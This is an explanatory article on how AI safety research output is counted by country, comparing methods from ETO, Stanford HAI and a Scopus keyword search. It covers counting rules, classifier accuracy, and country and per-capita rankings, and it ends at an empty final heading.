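# Which countries produce AI safety and alignment research

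## What is measured when a country's AI safety research is counted?

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend without harmful side effects. Several groups publish figures for how much of it each country produces, nearly all by counting scientific papers and sorting them by where the authors work. Which country ranks first depends on what each group counts as safety research, on the year, and on how the group credits papers with authors in more than one country. On the *AI safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, the United States is well ahead of China for 2019 to 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), covers a different set of papers under the heading "responsible AI". In that set, the United States led China by more than two to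 one in 2024, but China led by about two to one in 2025.

Safety is the broadest of the terms that recur in these counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, reviews research on both the capabilities and the risks of general-purpose AI systems. Alignment is the part of safety that aims to make a system's goals and behaviour match human intentions and values. One example, listed in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 paper by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and debate is a training method in which models argue against each other in front of a judge.

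Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unfamiliar, noisy or deliberately hostile. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) contains the classic example of a failure, in which an image classifier labelled a panda as a gibbon after a change too slight for a person to notice. Interpretability is research on how a model produces its outputs ("explainability" is the older and wider label). In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found patterns of activity inside a language model that corresponded to recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

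Counts of AI safety research include different topics. ETO includes robustness, explainability, value alignment and unwanted bias. Stanford HAI's "responsible AI" category also covers privacy. The totals therefore differ. Stanford HAI found 641 papers on "security and safety" at six conferences in 2025, while *Whose Safety?* (2026), using its own definition and list of venues, confirmed 1,282 safety papers for the same year.

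### From papers to a percentage

Producing a figure for any country takes the same five steps. Someone collects papers, selects those on safety, reads the authors' affiliations, assigns each affiliation to a country, and calculates the country's share.

ETO starts from the largest collection, a database of over 280 million scholarly articles merged from five platforms with duplicates removed, according to its *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus. A statistical classifier then picks out the safety articles (the next section covers how accurately). Stanford HAI's responsible AI count starts from papers accepted by the six conferences. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended an existing safety collection with papers from a list of 35 labs and some individual authors. A country ranking based on a collection like that would partly reflect which labs were on the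 list.

Assigning papers to countries by affiliation takes judgment. ETO matches the organisation that the author lists on the article to a standard organisation, then takes the country from the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research bodies, or from its own model if the registry has no entry. For AI publications in general, Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, an open database that may infer a missing affiliation from the author's most recent papers. For its list of the 100 most-cited AI papers, Stanford HAI assigns organisations to the country of their headquarters, so a paper from the London office of a Californian company would presumably count as American. Stanford HAI's charts show Hong Kong separately from China, so papers written wholly in Hong Kong are not included in China's total.

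These counts assign a paper to the country of its author's institution, whatever the author's nationality. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the public dashboard that carries its country counts, gives the example of a professor born and raised in Chicago who moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo. Her Texas papers still count toward the United States, while her later ones count toward Japan. (The dashboard's column notes use the term "author nationality" loosely.) Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the same rule to AI papers as a whole. Migration can therefore change a country's count even if nobody's research changes. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number of AI scholars moving there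 has dropped 89% since 2017.

### Five invented papers

Suppose that the whole world published five AI safety papers last year.

| Paper | Countries in the authors' affiliations |
|---|---|
| A | China |
| B | United States, China |
| C | United States, United Kingdom |
| D | United States, United Kingdom, Canada |
| E | none given |

Under whole counting, a paper counts once for every country listed in its authors' affiliations, so the United States gets one credit each for B, C and D. Under fractional counting, the countries on a paper split one credit, so the United States gets 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.33. China gets a full credit for A and half a credit for B.

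Paper E belongs to no country. Someone calculating each country's share of the papers can include it and divide by five, or exclude it and divide by four.

| | Whole count | Share of 5 | Share of 4 | Fractional count | Share of 5 | Share of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 60% | 75% | 1.33 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| China | 2 | 40% | 50% | 1.50 | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 40% | 50% | 0.83 | 16.7% | 20.8% |
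| Canada | 1 | 20% | 25% | 0.33 | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Sum (before rounding) | 8 | 160% | 200% | 4.00 | 80% | 100% |

The United States leads under whole counting, and China leads narrowly under fractional counting. American authors are on more papers, but all of those papers also have authors from other countries, while one paper has only Chinese authors.

The whole-counted shares sum to far more than 100% because the four papers with known affiliations are counted as eight credits. The same thing happens with real data. In Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, the top ten countries and territories have a total of 155 credits. In its responsible AI count for 2025, the top ten have 1,811 credits for 1,521 papers.

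ETO counts whole papers, as does Stanford HAI for AI publications in general. ETO's figure of 21% for the United States from 2019 to 2024 therefore means that 21% of AI safety articles had at least one author at an American organisation, not that Americans did 21% of the work.

Stanford HAI seems to use yet another denominator for its percentages of AI publications. They add up to exactly 100% when papers of unknown origin are included, which shouldn't happen if each country's whole count is divided by the number of papers. The most likely explanation is that Stanford HAI divides by the number of credits. In the invented example, there would be nine credits (eight plus one for paper E), and the American share would be 33% instead of 60%. It therefore isn't safe to compare ETO's percentages with Stanford HAI's, even where both groups count whole papers.

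### How to split a paper

Fractional counting can be done in several ways. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, give the example of a paper with five authors, four organisations and three countries. Dividing credit equally among countries gives each 0.33. Dividing it equally among authors gives the three countries 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. Crediting only the first author gives everything to the first country, and crediting only the corresponding author gives everything to the second. Waltman and van Eck generally prefer to divide credit by authors or by the addresses they list, because an even split between organisations probably misjudges who did the work when a paper has, say, nine authors at one organisation and one at another.

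They also argue against using whole counting to compare citation impact across fields. Whole counting counts a joint paper several times, so where joint papers also attract more citations, fields with a lot of collaboration look stronger than they are. Whole counting is a reasonable way to measure how many papers a country contributed to, but it doesn't show who led them. Bloomberg's *China Closing In on US as Leader in Global Science, Study Shows* (2025) reports an analysis of almost 6 million papers across the sciences, in which researchers based in China held 45% of the leadership roles in US–China joint studies in 2023, up from 30% in 2010. Whole counting doesn't capture this change because it gives each country one credit per joint paper in both years.

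A country's rank also depends on the unit counted. In *Whose fairness?* (2026), which covers research on bias in AI, the United States is first on every measure, but second place varies. China has more authors than the United Kingdom (241 to 183) and slightly more papers with a first author there (51 to 47), while the United Kingdom has more papers overall (79 to 60).

### Papers from nowhere

Leaving paper E in the denominator cuts every country's share by a fifth. In real databases the gap is often larger. Across ETO's whole corpus, 21% of articles have no author data, and 28% of the distinct organisations have no country. ETO keeps articles without affiliations in its worldwide total for a field, although they may drop out of the country counts. This is one reason the ten leading countries' shares of AI safety articles add up to only about 57%, even though whole counting raises the sum.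 The other reason is that more than ten countries publish. The published shares aren't enough to separate the two effects.

Stanford HAI reports the share of papers with no known country. For AI publications in general, that share jumped to 39.3% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to probable changes in metadata coverage. China's reported share that year was 17.8% and the American share 7.3%. Excluding the unknown papers would raise these to about 29% and 12%. The ratio between the two countries is the same either way, but changes over time are harder to interpret. The American share fell by 3 percentage points in the same year that the unknown share jumped, and some of that fall may be due to missing data.

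These gaps can distort a ranking unless they fall evenly across countries. If paper E was in fact written in Beijing, China would tie with the United States under whole counting, and changing the denominator would not reveal this. Small differences deserve little weight for this and other reasons. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* declines to read much into a drop of a couple of percentage points for American authors relative to European ones, because its numbers are estimates.

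### Volume and citations

ETO publishes three measures for each country. Volume is the number of articles, the top-cited count is the number of those articles among the 10% most cited in their year of publication, and average citations is the mean number of citations per article. A country can lead on one measure and trail on another. In research on autonomy, which includes self-driving technology and systems of several cooperating agents, China produced 19% of articles between 2019 and 2024 and the United States 18%, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Each had about 26% of the top-cited articles, but American articles averaged 143 citations and Chinese articles 120.

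Averages are the most misleading of these measures. In AI safety, Australia averages 50.9 citations per article and the United States 48.1, but Australia has a tenth as many articles, and a few highly cited papers can raise the average of a small set considerably. An article from 2019 has also had five more years to collect citations than one from 2024, so a country whose output has grown quickly has newer articles and, other things equal, a lower average. This probably explains part of China's gap with the United States and part of why India, whose yearly output grew almost sixteenfold over the period, averages 13. The top-cited measure largely avoids this problem because it ranks each article against others from the same year. Whole counting affects both citation measures, because a highly cited US–China paper counts in full towards both countries' figures.

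Citations are also a poor measure of quality. They reflect how much attention a paper got from other researchers, and a useful dataset or a readable survey can get more citations than a careful negative result. Paper counts don't reflect even that attention, since they count every article equally.

Publication counts leave out unpublished work. ETO notes that companies and armed forces may never write up much of what they do, and that it cannot tell how much is missing. This is a serious gap for AI safety because much of the relevant work happens inside the companies that build the most capable models. Counts can also miss some published work. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, none of the research it cites on safety cases for alignment had been formally peer reviewed, so a count of conference papers would miss it, while a count that includes preprints could include it.

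A paper count also does not measure how safe a country's AI systems are. A country's researchers can publish many papers on robustness while its companies deploy systems that use none of that work, and a developer in California can use a method published in Beijing the same day. ETO warns against using its figures to decide who is "ahead". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries' capacity for safety research, but for publications it checks only whether a country's institutions have published any such research since 2024. Its other indicators include dedicated funding, a national research institution and participation in joint evaluations.

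## How are AI safety papers identified, and how accurate is the selection?

Most counts of AI safety research use software to select the papers, because too many AI papers come out each year for anyone to read them all. ETO trained a classifier on examples its staff labelled, while Stanford HAI and some academic researchers search for keywords. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, picks Chinese papers by hand.

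Anyone counting AI safety papers first has to decide which ones qualify. When the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) began, it found no standard journal, no single category in the main research databases and no widely accepted definition of the field, so it wrote its own definition.

### ETO's definition

This definition, from June 2023, requires an article to focus on making AI systems do their intended jobs, with few harmful side effects, once they are in real use. It emphasizes real use because systems that perform well in the laboratory often meet different data, different requirements or malicious inputs after release.

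Besides robustness, explainability, alignment and unwanted bias, ETO usually includes research on monitoring and controlling AI systems, and on testing them in the settings where people will use them. It also includes reward specification, the problem of giving a system the right goal when that goal is hard to state. Less obvious topics include user training and systems that coordinate well with people.

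Exclusions also affect the totals. ETO leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, studies of AI research itself, and the use of AI to solve other safety problems, such as preventing crime or detecting network intruders. Papers on public policy and papers that stress benchmark gains are less likely to qualify. ETO also excludes articles whose relevance is unclear.

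The link to safety also has to be direct. An article on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but one arguing that AI developers should prefer utilitarian ethics probably wouldn't. An article on how AI might eventually destabilise certain governments probably wouldn't count either, and neither would a method for making AI models more accurate in general, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness.

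ETO calls the definition "broad by design". For someone who cares mainly about the risks of advanced AI, the count includes many articles that seem irrelevant, such as work on bias in credit scoring, and omits some that seem central, such as research agendas for alignment.

### From 2,806 labelled articles to a classifier

To count safety papers, ETO gathered AI articles from its corpus, along with recent papers from conferences, workshops and online repositories relevant to safety. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of these and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that houses ETO, independently labelled 256 of the same articles. The two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time, so trained readers using the same written definition disagreed on about 64 articles. Some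 of the agreement would have come from chance. Two readers who each randomly marked three in ten articles as safety research, roughly the proportion in ETO's test data (worked out below), would agree on about 58% of them.

A few thousand labels is a small number for training a classifier, so ETO used weak supervision, in which rough rules supply extra labels. It added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the labelled ones and split the combined set into 70% for training, 15% for developing the rules and 15% for testing.

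ETO then wrote 83 labelling rules. Of these, 69 were based on particular words, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year of publication. A hypothetical example is a rule that marks an article as safety research if its title contains "adversarial example". The other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the development articles. About five rules applied to each article on average, and the rules conflicted for 10.5% of articles.

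Software combined the rules' results into a provisional label for each training article, and ETO trained a logistic regression on those labels. A logistic regression gives a weight to each feature of an article, such as a word in the abstract, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. It can go beyond the rules by giving weight to words that often appear alongside the words in them.

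Finally, ETO ran the classifier on all the English-language articles in its corpus that a separate model had classified as about AI. Any safety article that the separate model missed never reached the safety classifier, and the safety classifier's accuracy figures don't account for these misses.

### How many of the selected articles belong?

ETO reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Precision is the share of selected articles that belong, and recall is the share of articles that belong that the classifier selected. F1 combines the two in a single number that is high only if both are high:

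F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.731 × 0.798 ÷ (0.731 + 0.798) = 0.763, or 76.3%

This is reasonable for such a loosely defined subject, but ETO's other classifiers have higher precision. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports 80% precision and 75% recall for cybersecurity, 86% and 73% for chip design and fabrication, and 88% and 100% for the development of large language models.

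What do these rates mean for the number of articles? The American share of 21% in ETO's figures corresponds to 11,829 articles, which implies that the classifier selected about 56,000 articles worldwide from 2019 to 2024. If 73.1% of them belong, about 41,000 are AI safety articles and 15,000 are false positives. Those 41,000 are only 79.8% of the articles that the classifier should have selected, so it missed about 10,000 others. The corrected total is:

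selected × precision ÷ recall = 56,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 51,000

More than a quarter of the articles ETO counts are not about AI safety, but the articles it misses largely offset these false positives, so its published total is only about 9% too high. The total is therefore more trustworthy than the list of papers behind it.

Even this correction is uncertain, partly because the test set was small. If ETO split the hand-labelled articles evenly across the three parts, only about 420 were in the test set. ETO doesn't state how many of those were on safety, but it reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is the average of the F1 for safety articles and the F1 for everything else. Combined with the other figures, this implies that about 31% of the test articles, or about 130, were on safety. With so few, precision and recall each have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either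 way.

The other is that safety articles were much more common in the test than in AI research as a whole, where ETO calls them a small "slice of the pie". Precision normally falls as the target becomes rarer, because there are more other articles to select wrongly. In the test, the classifier wrongly selected about 13% of the articles that weren't on safety (also calculated from ETO's figures). If it did that across the whole corpus, it would label more than an eighth of all AI research as safety research, which hardly fits ETO's description. Ordinary AI articles must be easier to reject than the ones in the test, some of which came from venues with a safety focus. The real precision could be above or below 73.1%, and checking a random sample of the 56,000 would help show which. ETO doesn't report such a check in its documentation, so 15,000 false positives is a rough estimate.

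### When errors differ between countries

Classifier errors change the country shares only if error rates differ between countries. If the rates are the same everywhere, every country's count shrinks by the same 8%. ETO doesn't publish accuracy by country, so the Chinese error rates in the last two rows below are invented. The selected counts are from ETO (11,829 for the United States and 6,772 for China), American accuracy stays at the reported level, and the corrected world total stays at about 51,000.

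| Accuracy for Chinese articles | Corrected US count | Corrected Chinese count | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as reported (precision 73.1%, recall 79.8%) | 10,800 | 6,200 | 21% | 12% |
| More false positives (precision 60%, recall 79.8%) | 10,800 | 5,100 | 21% | 10% |
| More missed articles (precision 73.1%, recall 60%) | 10,800 | 8,300 | 21% | 16% |

China's corrected share ranges from 10% to 16%, although every row uses the same published count. At the reported precision, China would match the United States if the classifier's recall for China's AI safety articles were about 46%, meaning that it missed more than half of them. An error that large seems unlikely for English-language articles over the whole period. Much smaller errors could change the order of Germany, the United Kingdom and India, whose published counts are within about 11% of one another.

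The error rates could plausibly differ by country. The classifier depends on wording, and researchers in one country may describe robustness work as "reliability" or "fault tolerance" more often than researchers in another. A country with a lot of research on detecting network intrusions might get more false positives, since that work shares many words with research on attacks against AI systems. Missing abstracts could also matter, because a classifier will make more mistakes when it has only a title. Only 41% of the articles in ETO's corpus have an English abstract, though the figure is probably higher for recent AI articles.

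The corpus also has gaps that better classification would not fix. ETO has lost access to many journals published in China and advises particular caution with its figures on Chinese organisations and authors.

### Has anyone checked the classifier since 2023?

The classifier dates from the launch of the Research Almanac in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, so the articles used to develop it mostly predate the boom in research on the safety of large language models. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify papers at three large conferences and found 101 safety papers in 2023 and 744 in 2025. Topics such as dangerous-capability evaluations and deception grew from almost nothing.

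Aiken and colleagues warn that keyword searches can go stale, and the same concern applies to a classifier trained with 69 rules that match words, patterns and dates. A paper on a newer topic such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training) may contain few of the terms that marked a safety paper in 2022, and missing such papers would lower recall. Researchers now also use "alignment" for routine work on making chatbots more helpful, and including those papers would lower precision.

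There is no sign that ETO has re-tested the AI safety classifier. ETO's log of major changes, which runs to October 2025, lists new data sources, new topics and a new model for matching organisations, but no new version or test of the safety classifier, though it might omit minor updates. Aiken and colleagues report no accuracy figures for AI safety. They describe an updated classifier for AI in general and a newer method for papers on language models and chips. The newer method uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise each paper and then classify it from the summary.

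The reported precision and recall are probably more accurate for articles from 2022 than for those from 2024. ETO also warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. Both problems affect the newest articles most, so if the classifier now misses a larger share of relevant articles than it used to, the published figures understate recent growth, especially for countries like China and India.

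### Stanford HAI's keyword search

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the AI Index chapter that contains the counts, uses a much smaller collection, drawn from six conferences. Four cover AI and machine learning in general (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS). The other two specialise in the social side of AI, with AIES covering AI, ethics and society, and FAccT covering fairness, accountability and transparency.

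According to the methodological appendix, Stanford HAI collected the papers from the conferences' websites and searched them for keywords in four groups: fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, security, and transparency and explainability. The security group includes "safety", "red teaming", "adversarial attack" and "fraud detection". People then checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias". For the rest, Stanford HAI used a language model to check from the title and abstract whether each paper fitted its category.

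These checks cover only papers that contain a keyword, so they can remove irrelevant papers but can't recover ones the search missed. The keyword list omits "alignment" and "robustness", although the chapter's own framework names robustness as a dimension of responsible AI. The search finds an alignment paper only if it also contains a listed word such as "safety", and it may miss a paper on image classifiers that fail in fog.

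The specialist conferences give a rough idea of how much the search misses. Nearly every paper at FAccT should have something to do with responsible AI, but Stanford HAI selected only 67% of FAccT papers in 2025 and 55% of AIES papers. Some of the others may cover subjects outside the four groups, such as AI's effect on the environment, but the search probably still misses a fair number of relevant papers. Stanford HAI doesn't report precision or recall, so readers can't correct its totals as they can ETO's.

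The search terms can also bring in papers that aren't about AI safety. "Causality" is on the transparency list, but many papers on causality have little to do with explaining AI systems. "Threat detection" and "cybersecurity" can bring in papers that use AI to protect computer networks, which ETO excludes. The language model may remove many of these papers, but Stanford HAI doesn't report how many papers the model removed.

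A paper can also belong to several groups, so the groups' counts can't be added together. In 2025, the four groups had 1,756 entries for 1,521 papers. Stanford HAI puts interpretability under transparency rather than "security and safety". This helps explain why the language-model classification in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found more safety papers at three conferences that year than the 641 in Stanford HAI's "security and safety" group at all six.

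### Searching for a phrase in Scopus

A simpler method is to search a large database for the name of the field. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus, which covers journals, conference papers and books, for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. It analysed 608 documents published between 1995 and June 2025.

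The search is easy to repeat, and most papers that use the phrase "AI safety" probably have something to do with it, but the search misses many relevant papers. It found 608 documents, 445 of them from 2019 to 2024, and ETO's selection for those years is more than 120 times larger. Papers on adversarial examples, bias or interpretability usually don't need the phrase "AI safety", and the search misses any that don't use it. It also misses preprints.

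Some of the search results are doubtful. A medical paper can match just because its abstract mentions "safe AI" in passing. Azmi and colleagues aimed to include only original, peer-reviewed work, but their set contains 15 conference reviews, eight notes, three editorials and an erratum.

The table below shows how the three selection methods would probably treat the same papers, all of them invented.

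| Paper | ETO | Stanford HAI | Azmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS paper on image classifiers in fog | In | Probably out (no keyword) | Only with the phrase |
| ICML paper on differential privacy | Usually out | In | Only with the phrase |
| Interpretability preprint, never published elsewhere | In | Out (not at a conference) | Out (not in Scopus) |
| Philosophy article on whether AI safety is a moral duty | Usually out | Out (in a journal) | In |
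| AAAI paper on using AI to detect network intrusions | Out | In, unless the check removes it | Only with the phrase |

The selection method changes the countries' ranking as well as the totals. In Azmi and colleagues' set, the United States has 37% of the documents, the United Kingdom 19%, Germany 9% and China 8%. In ETO's set, China is second with 12% and the United Kingdom has 4%. The databases and years differ slightly, but most of the gap is probably because British researchers use the phrase "AI safety" more often, while much of China's work on robustness is described in other terms.

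Individual researchers can also heavily affect the results in a set this small. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wrote 25 of the 608 documents. His university's total is also 25, which ties it with Oxford for first place in the world.

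## Which countries publish the most AI safety research?

The United States publishes the most. From 2019 to 2024, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772. Germany, the United Kingdom and India come next, with between 2,300 and 2,600 each.

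These figures come from the Research Almanac, which ETO updated in August 2026 to replace data for 2018 to 2023. The table also gives the number of top-cited articles from each country, meaning those among the 10% most cited for their year. The last column shows top-cited articles as a share of all the country's AI safety articles.

| Country | Articles | Share of world | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Share of top-cited | Top-cited as % of own articles |
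|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 30% | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 35.5 | 916 | 16% | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 32.3 | 264 | 5% | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 37.8 | 313 | 6% | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 13.0 | 100 | 2% | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 39.8 | 209 | 4% | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 50.9 | 230 | 4% | 19.4% |
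| France | 1,159 | 2% | 32.0 | 99 or fewer | – | 8.5% or less |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 25.5 | 100 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 26.9 | 99 or fewer | – | 10.6% or less |
| Singapore | 931 or fewer | – | – | 165 | 3% | 17.7% or more |
| South Korea | 931 or fewer | – | – | 99 | 2% | 10.6% or more |

ETO lists only the top ten countries on each measure, so some entries are upper limits. France and Japan, for example, are not on the top-cited list, so each has at most 99 top-cited articles, the count for South Korea in tenth place.

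The gap between the United States and China is 5,057 articles, about as many as Germany and the United Kingdom have combined. Germany and the United Kingdom are only 117 articles apart, which is too close to show which is ahead. The four European countries in the top ten have 7,265 articles combined, slightly more than China, but that total counts a paper twice if it has authors in two of those countries.

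### Who gains when only top-cited articles count?

The United States produces 21% of all AI safety articles and 30% of the top-cited ones. China's share is also higher among top-cited articles, at 16% compared with 12% overall. About 14% of each country's articles are top-cited, so the American lead over China is almost the same on both measures. The United States has 1.75 times as many articles as China and 1.79 times as many top-cited articles.

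In most of the leading countries, more than 10% of articles are top-cited, which is the share one would expect if citations were evenly distributed across countries. The top ten countries' shares add up to about 57% for all articles and about 73% for top-cited ones. This is probably partly because papers with authors in several countries tend to attract more citations, and each country gets full credit for them. Articles with no affiliation data may also be cited less often, which would lower every country's share of all articles more than its share of top-cited ones.

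Australia and Singapore gain the most when countries are ranked by top-cited articles instead of total articles. Nearly one in five Australian articles is top-cited, and Singapore, which isn't among the ten largest producers, ranks seventh for top-cited articles. The United Kingdom overtakes Germany. India loses the most, falling from fifth place to a tie for eighth with Italy, while France and Japan drop out of the top ten.

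The United States and China differ more in average citations per article (48.1 against 35.5). About three-quarters of this gap comes from the top-cited articles, which average 235 citations for the United States and 172 for China. The other articles average about 18 for the United States and 14 for China. Some of the difference between the top-cited articles is likely due to age, since China's articles are newer.

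Australia's articles average 50.9 citations, the highest in the top ten. A few famous papers don't seem to account for this, since 230 of its articles are top-cited. But ETO credits each paper in full to every country involved, so these figures don't show that Australian groups led the work.

### Is the United Kingdom really second?

Azmi and colleagues searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and found that the United States and the United Kingdom were the main contributors. Under ETO's broader definition, the United States still leads by a wide margin, but the United Kingdom is level with Germany and well behind China. The Scopus figures below cover 1995 to June 2025, and the last column compares the two counts.

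| Country | Scopus documents | Share of 608 | ETO articles, 2019–2024 | Scopus documents per 100 ETO articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 227 | 37% | 11,829 | 1.9 |
| United Kingdom | 115 | 19% | 2,471 | 4.7 |
| Germany | 55 | 9% | 2,588 | 2.1 |
| China | 49 | 8% | 6,772 | 0.7 |
| Australia | 30 | 5% | 1,186 | 2.5 |
| Canada | 28 | 5% | 1,486 | 1.9 |
| India | 27 | 4% | 2,327 | 1.2 |
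| France | 18 | 3% | 1,159 | 1.6 |
| Italy | 15 | 2% | 1,047 | 1.4 |
| Japan | 10 | 2% | 931 | 1.1 |

The last column would be roughly constant if the two methods selected the same kind of work. It is fairly close to 2 for the United States, Germany, Canada and Australia, but 4.7 for the United Kingdom and 0.7 for China. This is consistent with British researchers using the phrase "AI safety" more often and Chinese researchers using it less.

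The United Kingdom may also do better in the Scopus set because of the types of publication it includes. *Philosophical Studies* and *AI and Society* are among the most common journals in the set, while ETO's definition leaves out many articles about the ethics or politics of AI.

The difference in years covered doesn't explain China's low position. Only 43 of the 608 documents predate 2019, and more than half are from 2024 and the first half of 2025. If anything, this should favour China, since its output has grown faster than most leading countries'. The Scopus table lists Hong Kong separately, with 11 documents. Adding these to China's 49 could put China just ahead of Germany, depending on how many documents have authors in both places.

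Azmi and colleagues say that the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany account for over 65% of the research. They get this figure by adding the three countries' totals, so a paper by authors in London and Boston counts twice. The 20 countries and territories in their table have 716 credits for 608 documents. The three countries' combined share must therefore be lower, though still large. African countries have about 2% of the documents and Latin American countries about 1%.

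A few people can determine a country's position lower in the Scopus table. The Netherlands has 22 documents, the same as Spain and more than France. Utrecht University and the Dutch research organisation TNO have 11 each, and two of the most prolific authors in the set, N. M. Aliman and L. Kester, have 11 and 10. If these are largely the same papers, as seems likely from the similar counts, about half of the Dutch total comes from one collaboration.

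The United Kingdom also ranks second by number of papers in the research on bias that *Whose fairness?* covers, although American authors are on 389 of the 692 papers, nearly five times as many as British authors. Research is therefore concentrated in the United States and the United Kingdom in some parts of AI safety and in the work that researchers themselves label "AI safety", but not in the broad field that ETO counts.

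### How much of each country's AI research is about safety?

China is well ahead in AI research as a whole. From 2019 to 2024, it contributed to 25% of English-language AI articles and the United States to 14%, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. China also leads among top-cited AI articles, with 33% against 24% for the United States. The United States leads in safety research only because a much larger share of its AI research is about safety.

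Dividing ETO's safety counts by its AI counts gives the following shares. The world totals are estimates from the published percentages.

| Country | AI articles | AI safety articles | Safety share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 1,486 | 3.4% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% |
| Australia | 40,424 or fewer | 1,186 | 2.9% or more |
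| France | 40,424 | 1,159 | 2.9% |
| Italy | 42,216 | 1,047 | 2.5% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% |
| World | about 1.84 million | about 56,000 | about 3.0% |

The share of AI articles that are about safety is about three times as high in the United States as in China. If China matched the American share of 4.5%, it would have about 20,800 safety articles, far more than the United States. Even if ETO's classifier had missed half of China's safety articles, China's share would be only about 3%.

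The United Kingdom's 3.2% on this measure is close to the world figure and below Germany's 3.9%. Britain's strong showing in the Scopus search therefore doesn't come from an unusually large share of its AI researchers working on the topics that ETO counts as safety.

China's low share may be partly due to what its AI researchers work on. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* found that from 2017 to 2022, Chinese researchers concentrated more than American researchers on robotics and especially computer vision. The Americans had a slight lead in research on language and a larger one in safety. Publishing thousands of computer vision papers lowers safety's share of a country's AI research, even if the country has a sizeable group of safety researchers.

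Including the Chinese-language articles that ETO leaves out would raise China's AI total as well as its safety total, so it's hard to say whether its safety share would rise or fall.

Some articles also can't be assigned to a country. Even if no papers had authors in more than one country, the ten largest producers would account for only 57% of the world's safety articles, compared with 70% of its AI articles. The most likely explanation is that safety articles lack affiliation data more often, perhaps because more of them are preprints. If so, most of the national shares in the table are somewhat too low, and countries whose researchers rely most on preprints are undercounted the most.

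Older figures are similar. In 2024, Semafor reported ETO's finding that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021. ETO put the world figure at about 2% for 2017 to 2022. The rise to the current 3% probably reflects real growth in safety research, but ETO has also changed its data sources and how it matches authors to organisations since then. The change in the American figure from 5% to 4.5% is too small to be meaningful, especially as Semafor's percentages are rounded.

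### Output per person

Larger countries have more researchers, so the figures below compare output with population. They use rounded populations for about 2022 and the ETO counts for all six years.

| Country | Population (millions) | AI safety articles per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 26 | 46 |
| Canada | 39 | 38 |
| United Kingdom | 68 | 36 |
| United States | 335 | 35 |
| Germany | 84 | 31 |
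| Italy | 59 | 18 |
| France | 68 | 17 |
| Japan | 125 | 7 |
| China | 1,410 | 5 |
| India | 1,420 | 2 |

Australia is first. The United States no longer leads, and it is too close to Canada and the United Kingdom to rank the three in order. China produces about a seventh as much research per person as the United States.

The table lists the ten countries with the highest total output, so it leaves out small countries that may produce more per person. Singapore's 165 top-cited articles come to about 29 per million people, compared with about 9 for Australia and 5 for the United States. In the much smaller Scopus set, Singapore has about 3 documents per million people, Switzerland and the United Kingdom about 1.7 each, and the United States 0.7.

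Whole counting tends to inflate the per-capita figures of small countries. Their researchers have fewer colleagues at home and more often work with people abroad, and each joint paper gives the small country full credit, which is then divided by a small population. Singapore's lead over the United States in top-cited articles is probably too large to come from this alone, but fractional counting could easily change the ranking of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

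### How much of this research is international?

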